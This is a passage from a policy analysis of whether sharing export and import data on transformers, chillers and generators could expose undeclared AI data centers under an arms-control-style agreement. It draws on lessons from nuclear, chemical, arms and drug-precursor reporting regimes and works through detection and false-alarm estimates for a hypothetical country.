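The Additional Protocol's answer to home production is Annex I, under which states declare certain manufacturers, what they make and on what scale. A version for power equipment might say that a factory at a given address can build 20,000 MVA of transformers a year and built 14,000 last year. With trade data, the verification body could then estimate how much equipment stayed in the country:

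equipment kept at home = production + imports − exports − additions to factory stocks

For a country like China, this would yield a single very large number. It would not show where the equipment went, because Annex I does not require manufacturers to name their customers. To reveal an undeclared data center, the exchange would have to go well beyond the Protocol. It would have to treat domestic sales like exports and require the rating, serial number, buyer and address of use for each unit above the threshold.

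Manufacturers of large transformers already have information about the sites where the equipment will be installed. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that they make an average of about 1.3 units of each large design, and that the biggest transformers weigh around 400 tons. The IEA explains that engineers fit each one to the buyer's grid connection, load and available space. To do this, the manufacturer almost certainly has to know a good deal about the site, although a power company acting for somebody else could supply a misleading description.

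The paperwork would be manageable. Christoffersen puts world demand in 2025 at 2,672 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, each 1,000 MVA). If the average unit were 60 MVA, that would be about 45,000 transformers, or 140 a year for each of the 324 factories. Even if every unit were only 10 MVA, the average factory would report about 825 a year. Christoffersen's count of 2.6 million units cannot be right for this class, because that many units of 10 MVA or more would total nearly ten times the stated capacity.

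Smaller equipment would be harder to track. Pereira counts more than 80,000 configurations of distribution transformer in the United States. Makers of these transformers and of standard chillers often sell through wholesalers and building contractors, so they may never learn where a unit ends up. Either the wholesalers would have to report as well, or factories could declare annual totals for each customer and the verification body could ask about unusual ones. Heavy-duty gas turbines would be the easiest class to track, since three companies and their partners make most of them.

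The more serious problem is that a declaration of domestic sales, unlike an export declaration, comes from the suspected government, which could leave out three transformers.

Outsiders can check some of it. Christoffersen's survey used shipping records, public tender results, government lists of licensed manufacturers, and satellite images of factory expansions. A state would therefore find it hard to hide a large transformer factory, but it could more easily hide how much the factory produces. Christoffersen's estimates of what the factories could produce exceed world demand, yet buyers wait up to four years for a large transformer, according to the IEA. Either the factories run well below capacity or the estimates are too high. The three main transformers for a site with 100,000 H100s amount to 0.3 GVA, about 0.01% of a year's world demand, which is too little to show up in any estimate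 made from outside.

An analyst could partly check a factory's declared transformer output by comparing it with the factory's purchases of grain-oriented electrical steel, the special grade used in transformer cores. This steel accounts for more than 20% of a large transformer's cost. The comparison might expose a factory that concealed a tenth of its production, but not one that concealed three units.

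Inspectors could get better evidence inside the factory. Makers of large transformers need high-power laboratories to test them, and the test records should include every serial number. Under the Protocol, inspectors can request access to the manufacturers a state declares. A similar right for power and cooling equipment would let them compare the test records with the sales declarations. A determined government could falsify both, but it would need the factory's staff to cooperate.

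Foreign-owned factories might provide a second source of data. Hitachi Energy, which is based in Switzerland, has plants in China, and its head office presumably keeps some record of their sales. The exchange could ask the parent company's government to report those sales. The Protocol doesn't require this, and Chinese law might forbid the company to hand over the data.

### Trade inside the European Union

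A transformer shipped from an Italian factory to a German data center crosses a border without a customs declaration, because the European Union (EU) is a single customs area. EU statistics offices instead ask companies to report trade between members, with exemptions for small traders. An exchange that relied on customs declarations would miss these sales.

The amounts could be large. No published figure covers transformers alone, but IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* allows a rough estimate for clean-energy goods such as solar panels and batteries. China has a little over 35% of world exports of these goods, or about 50% if trade within the EU is excluded, which implies that sales between EU members make up nearly 30% of the total.

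An agreement could count the EU as one exporter, in which case the verification body would see equipment entering and leaving the EU but not moving within it. Europe would then resemble China, with a large manufacturing base serving a home market that the body could not see. Alternatively, each member state could declare its sales to the others. This would show more, but 27 governments would have to collect shipment details, including the address of use, that no customs form now gives them. The European Commission already files nuclear declarations with the IAEA, so a single office could at least gather the reports.

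### Shipments through third countries

Some equipment reaches its user through a dealer in another country. Suppose a Turkish factory sells a transformer to a dealer in Dubai, who resells it to a buyer in a third country. Türkiye records an export to the Emirates. The buyer's country normally records an import from Türkiye, because import statistics usually go by where the goods were made. The two records of the same transformer do not match, even though nobody has reported anything false.

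The Emirates' records could connect the two. *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2023) explains that trade data can record re-exports, which are foreign goods that a country sends on, separately from exports of its own products. This works only if the goods enter the middle country's statistics, and cargo that only changes ships in port usually does not.

Export totals alone are of little help to a verification body. For example, exports of large transformers from the Netherlands grew by $127 million in 2023, but the increase might have come from Dutch factories or from other countries' transformers passing through Rotterdam. The body would need the details of each shipment to know which.

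In an equipment exchange, the first exporter would have to state where the transformer will operate, as the Protocol's rule on "location of intended use" requires for nuclear items. But if the buyer is a dealer, it may not have found a customer yet, or may prefer not to name one. The dealer's government would then have to declare the second sale, and if it had not joined the exchange, there would be no record of where the transformer went next. Such dealers are an ordinary part of the business. One of them, Patrick Tarver of Bolt Electrical, told POWER that he buys from transformer makers in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere and supplies customers anywhere in the world.

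## What happened when other regimes compared exporters' and importers' reports?

Exporters' and importers' reports of the same trade often differ. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two reports do not match for about 70% of the transfers large enough to compare. Officials list ordinary causes, such as typing errors and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next. The IAEA seldom has two reports of the same export, so its cross-checks provide little evidence of how often such reports would agree. Exchanges of data on chemicals, arms and drug ingredients provide more evidence, as does the monitoring of Iraq's imports in the 1990s.

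### Chemicals with peaceful uses

The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Schedule 3, the least restrictive of the treaty's three lists, includes chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Schedule 2 covers more dangerous chemicals with fewer commercial uses, and Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost none.

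By the end of March each year, exporting and importing states both declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they traded with each partner in the previous calendar year. OPCW staff compare the two totals and count a discrepancy if they differ by more than a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of these chemicals to one another, according to OPCW (2025). Of the 807 transfers above the threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. The rate was similar in 2019, for which the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers, or 71%. The discrepancies persist even though the OPCW writes to the states concerned and publishes advice on how to resolve them.

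Reports on Schedule 1 chemicals agree far more often. States declared only 29 transfers for 2023, and for 28 of them, both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. This doesn't show whether they gave the same quantity. Schedule 1 chemicals are rare and tightly controlled, which must account for some of the difference. But states also have to notify the OPCW of each transfer in advance, so its staff can match the two sides' reports of a shipment instead of comparing annual totals.

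Late reports add to the mismatches, because until a state files, its partners' declarations have nothing to match. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that filed declarations on their past activities met the deadline. The next year was somewhat better, when 69 of 83 states filed at least part of their declaration on time, according to a separate report by OPCW (2025).

### Why the chemical figures disagree

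OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of mismatches between exporters' and importers' reports. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Some read "1,500 tonnes" as fifteen hundred tonnes and others as one and a half, because the comma marks thousands in some countries and decimals in others.

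Other discrepancies arise without any typing errors. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January counts as an export in one year and an import in the next, so it creates a discrepancy in both. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, while the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. The quantities add up exactly, but none of the three entries has a counterpart, so each counts as a discrepancy. The number of discrepancies is therefore higher than the number of shipments that exporters and importers reported differently.

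Reporting thresholds also cause mismatches. The treaty asks for national totals, but some governments collect reports only from companies that individually trade more than the threshold. In another OPCW example, the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state 2.6 tonnes, because each has left out its smaller traders. An equipment exchange that used annual totals to catch split purchases would have the same problem if several manufacturers each sold a little to the same site, because none of them could know that the site had passed the limit.

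Reports can also fail to match because an exporter names a country that the goods only passed through, or because a government does not know what has entered a free port on its territory.

When the OPCW asks about a discrepancy, each state checks its records and returns a form giving the cause. A reply can close a case without fully explaining the discrepancy. Suppose one state declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner declares importing 20. The exporter then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap falls from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy.

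A state that finds no error can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure. Cases where both states do this are among those most worth investigating. The OPCW's annual totals do not separate them from typing errors, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 567 discrepancies might have hidden something.

### Tanks and warships

Weapons are easier to count than tonnes of a mixture, so one might expect exporters' and importers' reports to match more closely. The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Through it, the UN asks governments to report each year on their transfers of seven categories of arms, according to UNODA, its disarmament office. Exporters and importers report separately, and reporting is voluntary.

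In 1997, exporters reported 152 transfers, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Only 96 of these went to countries that also took part in the register, so more than a third had no importer's report to check against. Of the 96, 40 matched what the importer had reported. The institute blames bureaucratic mistakes and differences in how countries interpret the seven categories and define when a transfer takes place. A government might count a tank when it signs the papers, when the tank leaves the factory or when the tank arrives.

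These figures are old, but the problem persists. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that keeps its own database of arms transfers, writes that exporters' and importers' reports should be almost mirror images, but that "in reality, there are big discrepancies". By comparing the reports with its database, SIPRI also found that some were incomplete or wrong. A third source helps because a mismatch between two reports doesn't show which one is mistaken.

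More detailed reports also help. In the late 1990s the United States began naming the type and model of the weapons it exported, and the Acronym Institute found that this clarified the source of many discrepancies. For transformers, the equivalent details would be the rating and serial number.

The register's larger weakness is missing reports. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found that participation had fallen to barely 25% of UN members. If each state independently had a one-in-four chance of reporting, both sides would report for only one pair of countries in sixteen. The actual coverage of trade is better because the largest exporters do report. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* argues that without these exporters, the international reporting systems would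 be almost worthless. Requiring reports seems to help. The Arms Trade Treaty obliges its members to report, and UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* notes that the treaty's reporting rates are higher than the register's.

### Notice before shipment

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, runs a system that gives governments advance notice of shipments of precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make illegal drugs. Many precursors also have legitimate uses. Under a 1988 convention, a government can require exporting countries to notify it before shipments of listed precursors leave. By November 2024, 122 governments had done so, according to INCB's precursors report for that year.

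The exporting government enters each planned shipment in PEN Online, an online platform for pre-export notifications. The importing government can then check whether the buyer is genuine and object if it is not. This avoids several of the OPCW's difficulties, since both governments look at the same entry and nobody has to match a December export with a January import.

In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices. Importing governments objected to 8% of them, up from 5% the year before. Most objections were for administrative reasons, and exporters released most of the shipments after nobody found evidence of anything illegal. Objections differ from mismatches between reports, but both require officials to look into many harmless cases to find a bad one.

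In March 2025, authorities used the system to stop three tons of the fentanyl ingredient 1-boc-4-piperidone, enough for as many as 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses (Mishra, 2026, *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*). The UN's drugs commission had voted in March 2024 to add the chemical to the list of controlled chemicals, and the controls took effect that December. Before then, exporters had no treaty duty to give notice of shipments. The list has proved easier to update than Annex II.

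INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports that importing governments had viewed 85% of the approximately 500,000 notices sent since 2006. About 75,000 were therefore never opened, and the Board is particularly concerned about importers in Africa. If an importer raises no objection, it may have approved the shipment or may never have seen the notice.

A shipment can also be diverted after an accurate notice. France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both used to make methamphetamine. The Board grew suspicious and, after meetings with the countries involved, concluded that the shipment had probably been diverted inside the European Union.

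INCB also has a check that does not depend on the importer's reply. Governments estimate how much of certain precursors their countries legitimately need each year, and the Board asks questions when planned shipments approach or exceed the estimate. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate. But more than 45 countries and territories had outdated estimates, some over ten years old, and several had set theirs far above what they import, which makes the check useless for them. Similar estimates for transformers would be harder to make, and governments could inflate them just as easily.

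The closest parallel to sharing data on power and cooling equipment is PEN Online Light, a companion system that INCB opened in October 2022 for chemicals outside the treaty's lists. These chemicals include caustic soda and acetic acid, which factories everywhere use. Participation is voluntary. In the system's first two years, 15 exporting governments sent almost 1,700 notices, about a twentieth of what the main system handles in one year. Importers objected to about 13% of them. INCB added 24 chemicals to the system in 2024 at China's request, so at least one major exporter has been willing to give advance notice of goods that no treaty requires it to report. The low number of notices suggests that most other major exporters have not.

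### Iraq had to report its own imports

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. To stop Iraq from rebuilding them once sanctions ended, UN inspectors and the IAEA designed a system to track its imports, including dual-use goods. The Council approved the system in resolution 1051 of 1996. The rules are in the Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995).

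Both Iraq and the supplier's government had to give notice of each shipment before it left. Each notice named the supplier, the goods, the end user and the expected date. A joint office in New York gave every transaction a number, which Iraq passed to the supplier so that it would appear on both sides' forms. The designers wanted the number to prevent confusion when the two sides described the same machine differently, a problem that still affects the OPCW's annual totals.

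The rules also gave Iraq a strong reason to report. If inspectors found a listed item that Iraq had imported without notice, they would presume it was for a banned purpose, and it could be destroyed or removed. They could visit any port or site without warning, tag equipment as it arrived and check that it was where Iraq had said it would be. If Iraq seemed to be buying more of something than its civilian industries needed, the office could ask every state to stop new sales.

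A separate rule covered transshipment, because an exporter could name a harmless destination and change it later. Any government that learned that a shipment's destination had been changed to Iraq had to tell the New York office.

UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) credits the system with providing "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq did not divert dual-use goods to banned activities. UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN inspection bodies in Iraq, was partly assessing its own work. Its assessment is also not a mismatch rate, so it can't be compared directly with the OPCW's figures.

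Another reason for caution is that nobody tested the system on the volume of trade that an ordinary economy produces. The designers intended it for a time when Iraq traded normally, but the main sanctions stayed in place until 2003. The system also depended on inspectors, who were absent from December 1998 to November 2002. UNMOVIC claims only that banned programmes did not revive while inspectors were present, and its summary shows Iraq's procurement through trading companies between 1999 and 2002. The United Nations had warned in 1995 that no part of the monitoring, including import notices, would be enough alone.

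### Iran needed permission

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took a stricter approach, set out in Security Council resolution 2231. A government that wanted to sell listed nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran for most civilian purposes had to submit a proposal to the Council, with a certificate from Iran stating the end use. A working group of the deal's members, including Iran, reviewed the proposal before the Council decided. The seller had to report the delivery within ten days.

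This procurement channel checked items after shipment, at the place of use, rather than comparing two reports of the same shipment, so it produced no mismatch rate. Iran had to let the IAEA visit the locations of specialized nuclear items and let the exporting state verify how buyers used dual-use items. Any listed item that arrived outside the channel was a violation, so inspectors did not have to judge whether it was suspicious.

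The channel ended with the deal. In September 2025 the UN reimposed its earlier sanctions after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking its commitments. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are legally in force.

Case-by-case permission is practical for one country's purchases of specialized goods but would be much harder to apply to the world's trade in transformers. Both Iraq and Iran accepted their permission systems under heavy pressure that a state joining an AI agreement would not normally face.

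### Comparing two countries' records of transformers

An equipment exchange could also make mirror comparisons from ordinary trade statistics, setting one country's recorded exports beside its partner's recorded imports. The two seldom agree even when everyone is honest. UN Comtrade's *Exports from one country may not always align perfectly with the imports* gives several reasons:

- Import values include freight and insurance, while export values do not.
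- Goods may leave in one year and arrive in the next.
- Goods may travel through a third country.
- Goods may spend months in a customs warehouse.
- The two countries may classify the same goods differently.

The example below applies some of these to South Korean sales of large transformers to the United States. The amounts are invented, and each transformer is assumed to be worth $3 million.

| | Transformers | Value, $ million |
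|---|---|---|
| Exports to the United States in Korean records | 50 | 150 |
| Left in December, arrived the next January | −4 | −12 |
| Left the previous December, arrived this January | +2 | +6 |
| Sold to a Canadian dealer, then resold to a US buyer | +3 | +9 |
| Shipped in pieces that US customs classified as parts | −2 | −6 |
| Freight and insurance, at 8% | 0 | +12 |
| Imports from South Korea in US records | 49 | 159 |

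The two countries recorded 11 transformers differently, but their totals differ by only one. Their reported values differ by $9 million, the price of three transformers, although none is missing. Comparing counts is therefore safer than comparing dollar values, but neither comparison shows how many separate differences lie behind the totals. If the importing government had also left out three transformers for a secret site, its total would be 46, and late shipments alone could still explain the gap of four.

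Ordinary causes of a mismatch leave traces that an analyst can check. A shipment that arrived late appears in the next year's imports. A Korean transformer resold from Canada to the United States appears in Korea's exports to Canada, not in its exports to the United States. A machine that customs classified as parts should appear under the code for parts. Freight raises the reported value without changing the number of machines.

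Governments could do more to reduce mismatches caused by classification than those with other causes, though not quickly. When the UN's drugs commission put 18 new chemicals under control in 2024, INCB asked the World Customs Organization to give them their own codes. Those codes will come with the 2028 edition of the Harmonized System, and INCB has asked governments to use voluntary codes in the meantime. A separate code for coolant distribution units, which now share one with miscellaneous machinery, would take a similar time to arrive.

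A gap deserves more suspicion if it matches none of these patterns and the importing government cannot explain it. The rules for Iraq listed other warning signs, such as a change of destination after shipment and purchases beyond any plausible civilian need. Even then, the cause may be an ordinary crime, such as an importer understating the price of a transformer to pay less duty or a company evading sanctions unrelated to AI.

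## Could cross-checking reveal an undeclared AI data center?

Sharing export data on power and cooling equipment could plausibly reveal an undeclared site of 100,000 H100s in a country that imports this equipment. It would be most useful to compare the addresses in export declarations with the importing state's list of data centers, because exporters' and importers' figures might match perfectly even if the site was undeclared. Analysts would still have to pick out a handful of shipments from thousands of ordinary ones, and with a crude test, more than 98% of their alarms would be false.

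### What the records would show

Suppose Ruritania, the invented country in the IAEA's sample forms, has joined an AI agreement but secretly builds a site for 100,000 smuggled H100s. The computers draw 130 MW and the whole site draws 156 MW. Ruritania makes no large electrical equipment, so it buys three main transformers from South Korea, 66 smaller ones from Türkiye, 82 chillers from Italy and 52 diesel generators from Germany. All four exporting countries belong to the exchange. The buyer is a property company that says it is developing an industrial park. By Epoch AI's cost model, a site this size costs about $4.9 billion, including roughly $1.6 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling.

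| Record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Export declarations | The four exporting governments and the verification body | Type, rating, serial number, buyer, address and date |
| Import records | Ruritania's customs office | The same machines |
| Data center declarations | The verification body | No data center at the address |
| Grid connection | Ruritania's power company | A new customer drawing up to 156 MW |
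| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | A large building with chillers and a substation |

Comparing South Korea's export records with Ruritania's import records would probably reveal nothing. Transformers are legal to buy, so Ruritania has no need to hide them from its own customs office. If it records all three transformers, the two countries' figures will match. The comparison would catch only a government that falsified its import records, which a careful government wouldn't do.

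Comparing addresses is more promising. The export declarations show three 100 MVA transformers at an industrial park where Ruritania has declared no data center. That alone is weak evidence, since most large transformers go to other kinds of sites. A related check would compare the purchase with the buyer's ordinary business, but a property company would have a good reason to buy transformers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates the equivalent check for chips, which compares a customer's declared use of computing with its line of business, as low in effectiveness.

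The full set of equipment is harder to explain without a data center. An analyst could flag any address that received more than 20 MVA of transformers, 10 MW of cooling and 10 MW of backup generators within two years and had no declared load to match. The Ruritanian site exceeds all three limits several times over. A semiconductor factory, an airport or a central plant that supplies chilled water to a whole district of a Gulf city might also exceed them, but each country has few of these and most are easy to identify.

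The rule works only if all the equipment is delivered to the same address. If Ruritania's power company takes delivery of the transformers at its own depot, the declarations for the industrial park show chillers and generators but no transformers. An analyst might also notice that pattern, but only with a rule for detecting it.

### What would settle the question

The verification body would start by asking Ruritania what the equipment is for. Article 4.d of the IAEA's model text gives a state the chance to clarify before inspectors request access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The IAEA may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. For transformers, the body could ask for each unit's location and a photograph of its nameplate. An honest factory owner could answer within days, so asking first would clear up many false alarms without a visit.

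If the answer did not satisfy the body, it could ask to send inspectors. The Protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice for most such visits. At a location that the state confirmed as the destination of an export, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and examine production and shipping records. Environmental samples can reveal past nuclear work because traces of uranium can remain on surfaces long after the work has stopped. Computing leaves no such residue, but the Ruritanian site would hold 12,500 servers of eight chips each, too many to remove overnight. Inspectors would have to go inside to see the servers, because an AI hall can look like any other data center from outside. Ruritania could ask for managed access, under which the two sides agree on arrangements to protect commercial secrets.

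The Protocol's right of access to the destination of an export applies only to the location that the importing state identifies. If Ruritania named a different address or answered "not received", inspectors could still ask to visit the address in South Korea's declaration, but they would have to take environmental samples first and could look around only if the samples did not resolve the question. This weakness matters more for transformers than for nuclear equipment, because samples taken at a data center would provide no information about computing and would only delay the inspection.

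Ruritania could also refuse the visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume the refusal indicates a substantive violation.

The inspectors' task would be easier if the agreement covered unfinished sites. Under the definition in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a facility under construction is undeclared if the state was required to report it and did not. States must give the Agency preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Under a similar rule, Ruritania would have broken the agreement before the first transformer arrived, and inspectors would not have to find any chips. They would still have to show that the unfinished building was meant to be a data center.

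### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

share real = (U × d) ÷ (U × d + H × f)

U is the number of records from undeclared sites, and d is the detection rate, the share of those records that the test flags. H is the number of harmless records, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless records that the test flags.

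Nobody has measured these numbers for power equipment, so the values here are assumptions. Suppose the verification body receives 10,000 records a year, of which 10 come from an undeclared site. Its test flags 80% of those 10 and 5% of the rest:

- real alarms = 10 × 80% = 8
- false alarms = 9,990 × 5% = about 500
- share real = 8 ÷ 508 = 1.6%

The body would have to look into about 63 alarms for each real one. The IAEA made only 183 complementary access visits in 2018, so an AI body of similar size could not visit all 508 locations and would have to settle nearly all the cases by letter.

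Flagging an address only if it receives several types of equipment and has no declared load could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. For example, 5% of harmless records might involve suspiciously large transformers. A fifth of those addresses might also receive large chillers, and a tenth of the addresses with both might also receive generators and have no declared load, which multiplies out to 0.1%. The test would then raise about 10 false alarms and 8 real ones.

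That result is probably too favorable, because a stricter test also misses more data centers. If the exchange had an 80% chance of recording each of three equipment types at the right address, and these chances were independent, it would record all three only 51% of the time.

| Assumptions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detected, 5% false alarms | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
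| 80% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 51% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 80% detected, 0.1% false alarms, 100,000 records | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 80% detected, 70% false alarms | 8 | 6,993 | 0.1% |

The last row shows what would happen if analysts flagged every mismatch between two governments' reports and mismatches were as common as they are for chemicals.

The assumed 10,000 records may be too few. If 13% of the world's transformers above 10 MVA cross a border and the average unit is between 10 and 60 MVA, exporters ship between 6,000 and 35,000 of them a year. Chillers, generators and smaller transformers could easily bring the total above 100,000. The assumed number of real cases may also be too high, since in many years there might be no undeclared site, and then every alarm would be false.

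The detection rate is also misleading because the 10 records come from one project, and a buyer who gives one supplier a false address will probably give it to all of them. An 80% detection rate could therefore mean that the body finds eight sites in ten and misses every record from the other two. If each record instead had its own 80% chance of raising an alarm, the body would miss all 10 only once in ten million cases.

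A complete list of ordinary data centers would probably reduce false alarms the most. A conventional cloud data center buys the same transformers, chillers and generators as an AI site, so if states declared only their AI sites, the test would flag every new conventional one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a registry might also have to cover data centers without AI chips that could later switch to AI. They mention a possible threshold of 1 MW, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. Map coordinates would help too, because the same address can look quite different on Korean and Italian forms.

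Other conditions would make both rates worse. Part of the pattern is missing whenever an exporter is outside the exchange or a dealer cannot say where a machine will end up. Rapid construction of legitimate data centers adds harmless records that look exactly like the suspicious ones.

Researchers could start measuring the detection and false-alarm rates before there is a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Researchers could collect shipment records for the database's sites in importing countries and count how many of those sites a given rule would have flagged. The other addresses the rule flagged would give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate. The measured detection rate would overstate how well the rule finds hidden sites, because most owners of the sites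 in the database had no reason to hide them.

### Would the warning come in time?

Under the Protocol's deadlines, the verification body might first hear of the transformers five months after they left South Korea.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The transformers leave South Korea | 1 January |
| The quarter ends | 31 March |
| South Korea's declaration is due | 30 May |
| Ruritania's reply is due, if the body asks on 30 May | 29 July |

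A shipment on the first day of the quarter would appear in the export data after 149 days, and one on the last day after 60. The average delay is about three and a half months. Ruritania then has 60 days to confirm the import, so the slowest case takes nearly seven months, not counting the time analysts need to spot the pattern or the time needed for any visit.

Five months is short compared with the wait for the equipment. In the second quarter of 2025, the average lead time for power transformers was 128 weeks (about two and a half years), according to a Wood Mackenzie survey of the US market reported by Power Magazine. *Rystad Energy's Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. The queue for gas turbines is longer still. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova expected to reach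 an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its orders and reservations equal almost six years of production.

But the export declaration describes a shipment, so it comes only after the factory has made the equipment. The relevant time is therefore how long the site takes to start running once the transformers arrive. *Epoch AI's Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data center, somewhat cheaper than the one in Ruritania, takes one to two years to construct. *Epoch AI's Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt, and xAI projected only 12 months for its Colossus 2 site.

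If construction takes 18 months and the transformers arrive halfway through, the site would start up around 1 October. Ruritania's reply would be due two months before that, which leaves time for a visit. But if the transformers were among the last things to arrive and the site started up on 1 April, it would have been running for two months by the time South Korea's declaration was due.

The harm done in those months depends on the agreement's limit. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for the H100, the site would pass their limit of 10^24 FLOP within three hours of starting up. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, which the site would take about four months to reach. A training run that began on 1 April would pass that limit around 30 July, a day after Ruritania's reply was due.

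The IAEA faces a similar problem with nuclear material and sets the timing of its checks accordingly. It estimates in its glossary that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components, but 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Quarterly reports would be far too slow to catch the theft of the metal. They suit centrifuge parts better, because a state that has just bought parts still has to build a plant and enrich the uranium. A data center transformer falls somewhere between the two, because it arrives late in a project that may need only a few more months.

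Reports of orders would give much more warning than reports of shipments. If South Korea had declared the three transformers when the property company ordered them, the verification body would have known about them a year or more before they left the factory. But the buyer might not yet have chosen a site, and some orders would be cancelled, so these early reports would contain more errors.

### Smaller and scattered sites

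Everything so far assumes a site large enough to stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how hidden computing becomes harder to detect as sites shrink, and the site sizes they used can also be applied to an equipment exchange. The table combines their findings with the power and transformer capacity calculated for the example site.

| H100s at the site | Site power | Transformers needed | Data centers in or above this class | Satellite detection if nobody hides the site |
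|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 156 MW | 164 MVA | No estimate | Works |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 16 MVA | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 1.6 MVA | 1,325 to 30,000 | Breaks down |
| 100 | 160 kW | 160 kVA | 10,000 to 30,000 | Breaks down |

The counts of data centers come from a 2023 study and probably miss many in China. They also leave out other buyers of the same equipment. At 10,000 H100s, a site's steady demand for power resembles that of a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Mines usually have little backup power, so flagging only sites that also buy generators would exclude many of them. At 1,000 H100s, a site buys about what a large hospital buys, including the generators, and no combination of equipment would distinguish the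 two.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out actively concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. If nobody hides the site, they rate information gathering, which includes sales records, as effective down to 10,000 H100-equivalents and partly effective below that.

Export data would help most against a state that hides the building but not the purchases. An underground site is hard to see from space, and one with its own turbines never appears in the power company's records. Both still need transformers and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that satellite images and power records are independent of each other, so combining them narrows the list of suspects more than using either alone. Export declarations would add a third source. But a government that buried a data center would surely try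 to disguise its purchases too, and any success would lower the detection rate.

Chips scattered across many sites would be harder to detect. With a threshold of 10 MVA, none of the transformers at Scher and Thiergart's 20 scattered sites would appear in the exchange. Suppose the threshold fell to 2 MVA, the number of records rose to 200,000, and each of the 20 sites accounted for four of them. If the test flagged half of those 80 records and 0.1% of the rest, 40 of the 240 alarms would be real, which is workable. But smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so the false-alarm rate could be higher. At 1%, only 40 of about 2,040 alarms would be real.

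Scattering also gives inspectors more chances to find a site. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 5% each, the chance is 64%, and at 1% it is 18%. One discovery would expose the violation even if the other 19 sites stayed hidden, and the supplier or buyer of that site's equipment might lead inspectors to the rest. The chances would not be independent if the sites had something in common, such as a front company that bought equipment for all of them. Inspectors would then be likely to find either most of the sites or none.

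### Checking a suspicion or a declared total

Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that detect vibration from underground machinery as useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching, because someone must first place them near the suspected site. Export declarations do not require a suspected site, but they too would work much better once there was a suspicion to check.

Suppose a whistleblower's report gives the verification body reason to think there is a 25% chance that a certain building is an undeclared data center. The body searches the export data for equipment sent there, using the crude test that flags 80% of real sites and 5% of harmless ones:

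chance after a match = (25% × 80%) ÷ (25% × 80% + 75% × 5%) = 84%

A match was right only 1.6% of the time in a blind search, but it is far more reliable here because the body started with a much better idea of where to look. The 84% figure is somewhat too high, because a building that attracts suspicion is probably large and industrial, and such buildings buy transformers whatever they are for. If 30% of the harmless ones would also produce a match, the chance that a match indicates an undeclared data center falls to 47%, which is still enough to justify a visit.

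Finding no equipment would lower the chance from 25% to about 7%. That result is informative only in a country that imports its equipment. In China, a search of foreign export declarations would find nothing for almost any data center, declared or not.

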